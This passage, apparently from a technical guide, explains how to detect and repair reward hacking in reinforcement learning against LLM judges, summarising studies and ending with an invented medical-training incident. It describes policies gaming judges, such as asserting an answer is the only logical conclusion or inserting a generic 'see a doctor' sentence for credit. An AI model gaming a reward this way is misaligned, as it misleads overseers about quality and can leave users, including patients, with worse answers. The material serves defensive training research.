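A strong model groups the criteria once per prompt before training, using at most 3,000 tokens per attempt. The paper does not report how much compute the judge used during training. It also tested avoiding the scorer by training a model to imitate published high-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning. This model reached 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, but the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on a graduate-level science test.

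### Mixing in known answers

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics, using the same model as both policy and judge. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and assert that this answer was the only logical conclusion. Stopping early avoided the collapse but did not make the judge less vulnerable to this tactic.

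They then added the correct answer to the judge's prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable with answers for 10% of problems and declined only slightly with answers for 1%, or about one problem in each batch of 96. The method adds no judge calls, and each run fitted on one GPU.

The reward is a log-probability, which may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose the judge gives a persuasive wrong solution a 0.99 probability of being correct and a plain solution 0.95. The persuasive one gains about 0.04 in log-probability. If the judge is given the correct answer, it might assign 0.001 to the wrong solution and 0.99 to a correct one, a difference of 6.9. Even if the judge has the answer for only 1% of problems, the average penalty is about 0.07, which outweighs the gain. Rentschler and Roberts do not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the large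 difference reaches the update in full. GRPO does, which would shrink the difference to the scale of any other group's, and 1% might then be too little.

For open-ended tasks, developers would need trusted reference answers instead of correct ones. The tests with 10% and 1% covered only mathematics, so they don't show how many reference answers an essay or medical task would need.

### Checking that a repair works

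A repair should pass four checks before the full run resumes.

1. **Re-score the anchor set.** It should include exploiting responses, which should lose credit, and good responses, which should keep it. Repairs often fail one of these tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote new tests to close loopholes in programming tasks, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. A judge counted seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.
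2. **Restart from a checkpoint before onset.** Later checkpoints may already have the habit. The checkpoint where quality peaks can be too late, because real improvement and exploitation can grow together for a while. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model had learned to cheat at a number puzzle from examples in its earlier fine-tuning data. Removing those examples kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. If they had stayed in the data, restarting reinforcement learning from its first step would not have removed the habit.
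3. **Compare repaired and unrepaired branches.** *RARE*'s branch tests provide the design. A reference judge or people should grade both branches, because each branch's own reward uses a different scale.
4. **Look for the next flaw.** In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an attacker model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 rubrics after their first repair. In the same way, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had been exploiting, the policy moved to another.

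*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* runs a version of the first check by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. When the reward was a weighted sum, naming an extra item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. With ProRubric, the same edits raised and lowered the reward by 2.2 points each. A harmless paraphrase moved either reward by about one point, so ProRubric's incentives were better but still weak.

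A repair that targets only wording may leave the exploit's mechanism in place. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated regulations in which new rules named an exploit's visible features. The policy followed the rules literally but kept exploiting the same structure.

### Which thresholds are judgement calls

Developers can measure how noisy a score is, but they have to decide how much risk to accept. For example, Deng and colleagues set the threshold for the onset of exploitation at half of all responses. CHERRL uses lower thresholds, and the choice of threshold changed the measured onset by up to 142 steps in a single run.

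| Decision | What developers can measure | What they have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Has the scorer changed? | Variation between repeated scores of the anchors | The acceptable false-alarm rate |
| Should the run stop? | Noise in the reference score | How many falls to wait for, and how large |
| When did exploitation begin? | The exploit's share of responses at each checkpoint | The share that counts as onset |
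| Is the gap between judges too wide? | Its growth since the start, and the training judge's error rate in a human-labelled sample | How much undeserved credit to tolerate |
| Is the repair good enough? | How many exploits it rejects and how many good answers it keeps | How many good answers to lose for each exploit caught |

Developers should record these choices before training, because relaxing a threshold is tempting once a promising run has crossed it. A medical model probably needs stricter limits than one that writes advertising slogans.

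### A worked incident

In this invented case, developers are training a medical policy and save a checkpoint every 25 steps. At step 200, they add two criteria to the rubric, and the average score drops from 0.74 to 0.61. By step 300, it has recovered to 0.73. But the reference judge's score has fallen at two checkpoints in a row, by more than the 0.01 variation expected from repeated scoring. This meets the team's stopping rule, so they pause the run.

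Some of the team blame Monday's update and want to undo it. The old anchors still get their usual scores under the old rubric, so the judge model itself seems unchanged. The team then scores held-out responses from both checkpoints with both rubrics:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Step 300 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Monday's drop came from the rubric update, since the same responses scored 0.13 lower under the new rubric. The policy has since gained 0.10 under the old rubric and 0.12 under the new one. If part of that gain is undeserved, most of the undeserved part probably comes from criteria that both rubrics share, so undoing the update wouldn't help. Scores within groups are still well spread, so saturation is unlikely.

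The team next looks at criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects. Most cases involve an old criterion, which asks for warning signs specific to the patient's condition. The policy has begun to write "See a doctor if your symptoms get worse" in place of specific signs, and the training judge gives it credit. People review 100 of these cases and agree with the reference judge in 85. The team then counts the stock sentence at each checkpoint:

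| Step | Training judge, new rubric | Reference judge, new rubric | Answers with the stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 225 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9% |
| 250 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 22% |
| 275 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 48% |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 71% |

They keep Monday's criteria and rewrite the judge's instructions for the old criterion, so that an answer must name at least one sign specific to the condition. If they had to release a model that day, they would choose step 250, which has the highest reference score. But over a fifth of its answers already contain the stock sentence, so they resume training from step 200.

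Before doing so, they re-score saved answers with the repaired judge. Of 100 answers that contain only the stock sentence, it accepts 7, compared with 88 before the repair. Of 100 that list specific signs, it accepts 94, compared with 96 before. They then train two branches with the repaired judge for 75 steps. The original run already provides one branch with the unrepaired judge, and they add another with a different random seed.

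| Branch at step 275 | Its own training score | Reference judge | Answers with the stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired, original run | 0.71 | 0.49 | 48% |
| Unrepaired, new seed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Repaired, first seed | 0.66 | 0.54 | 5% |
| Repaired, second seed | 0.65 | 0.53 | 7% |

Judged by reward alone, the unrepaired branches would have looked better. Before continuing from the first repaired branch, the team reads its highest-scoring answers to check for the next exploit. Some contain long lists of warning signs that have little to do with the patient. These lists appear in 9% of answers, up from 4% at step 200. The team decides that this is too few to stop again, but adds examples to the anchor set and counts the lists at every checkpoint.
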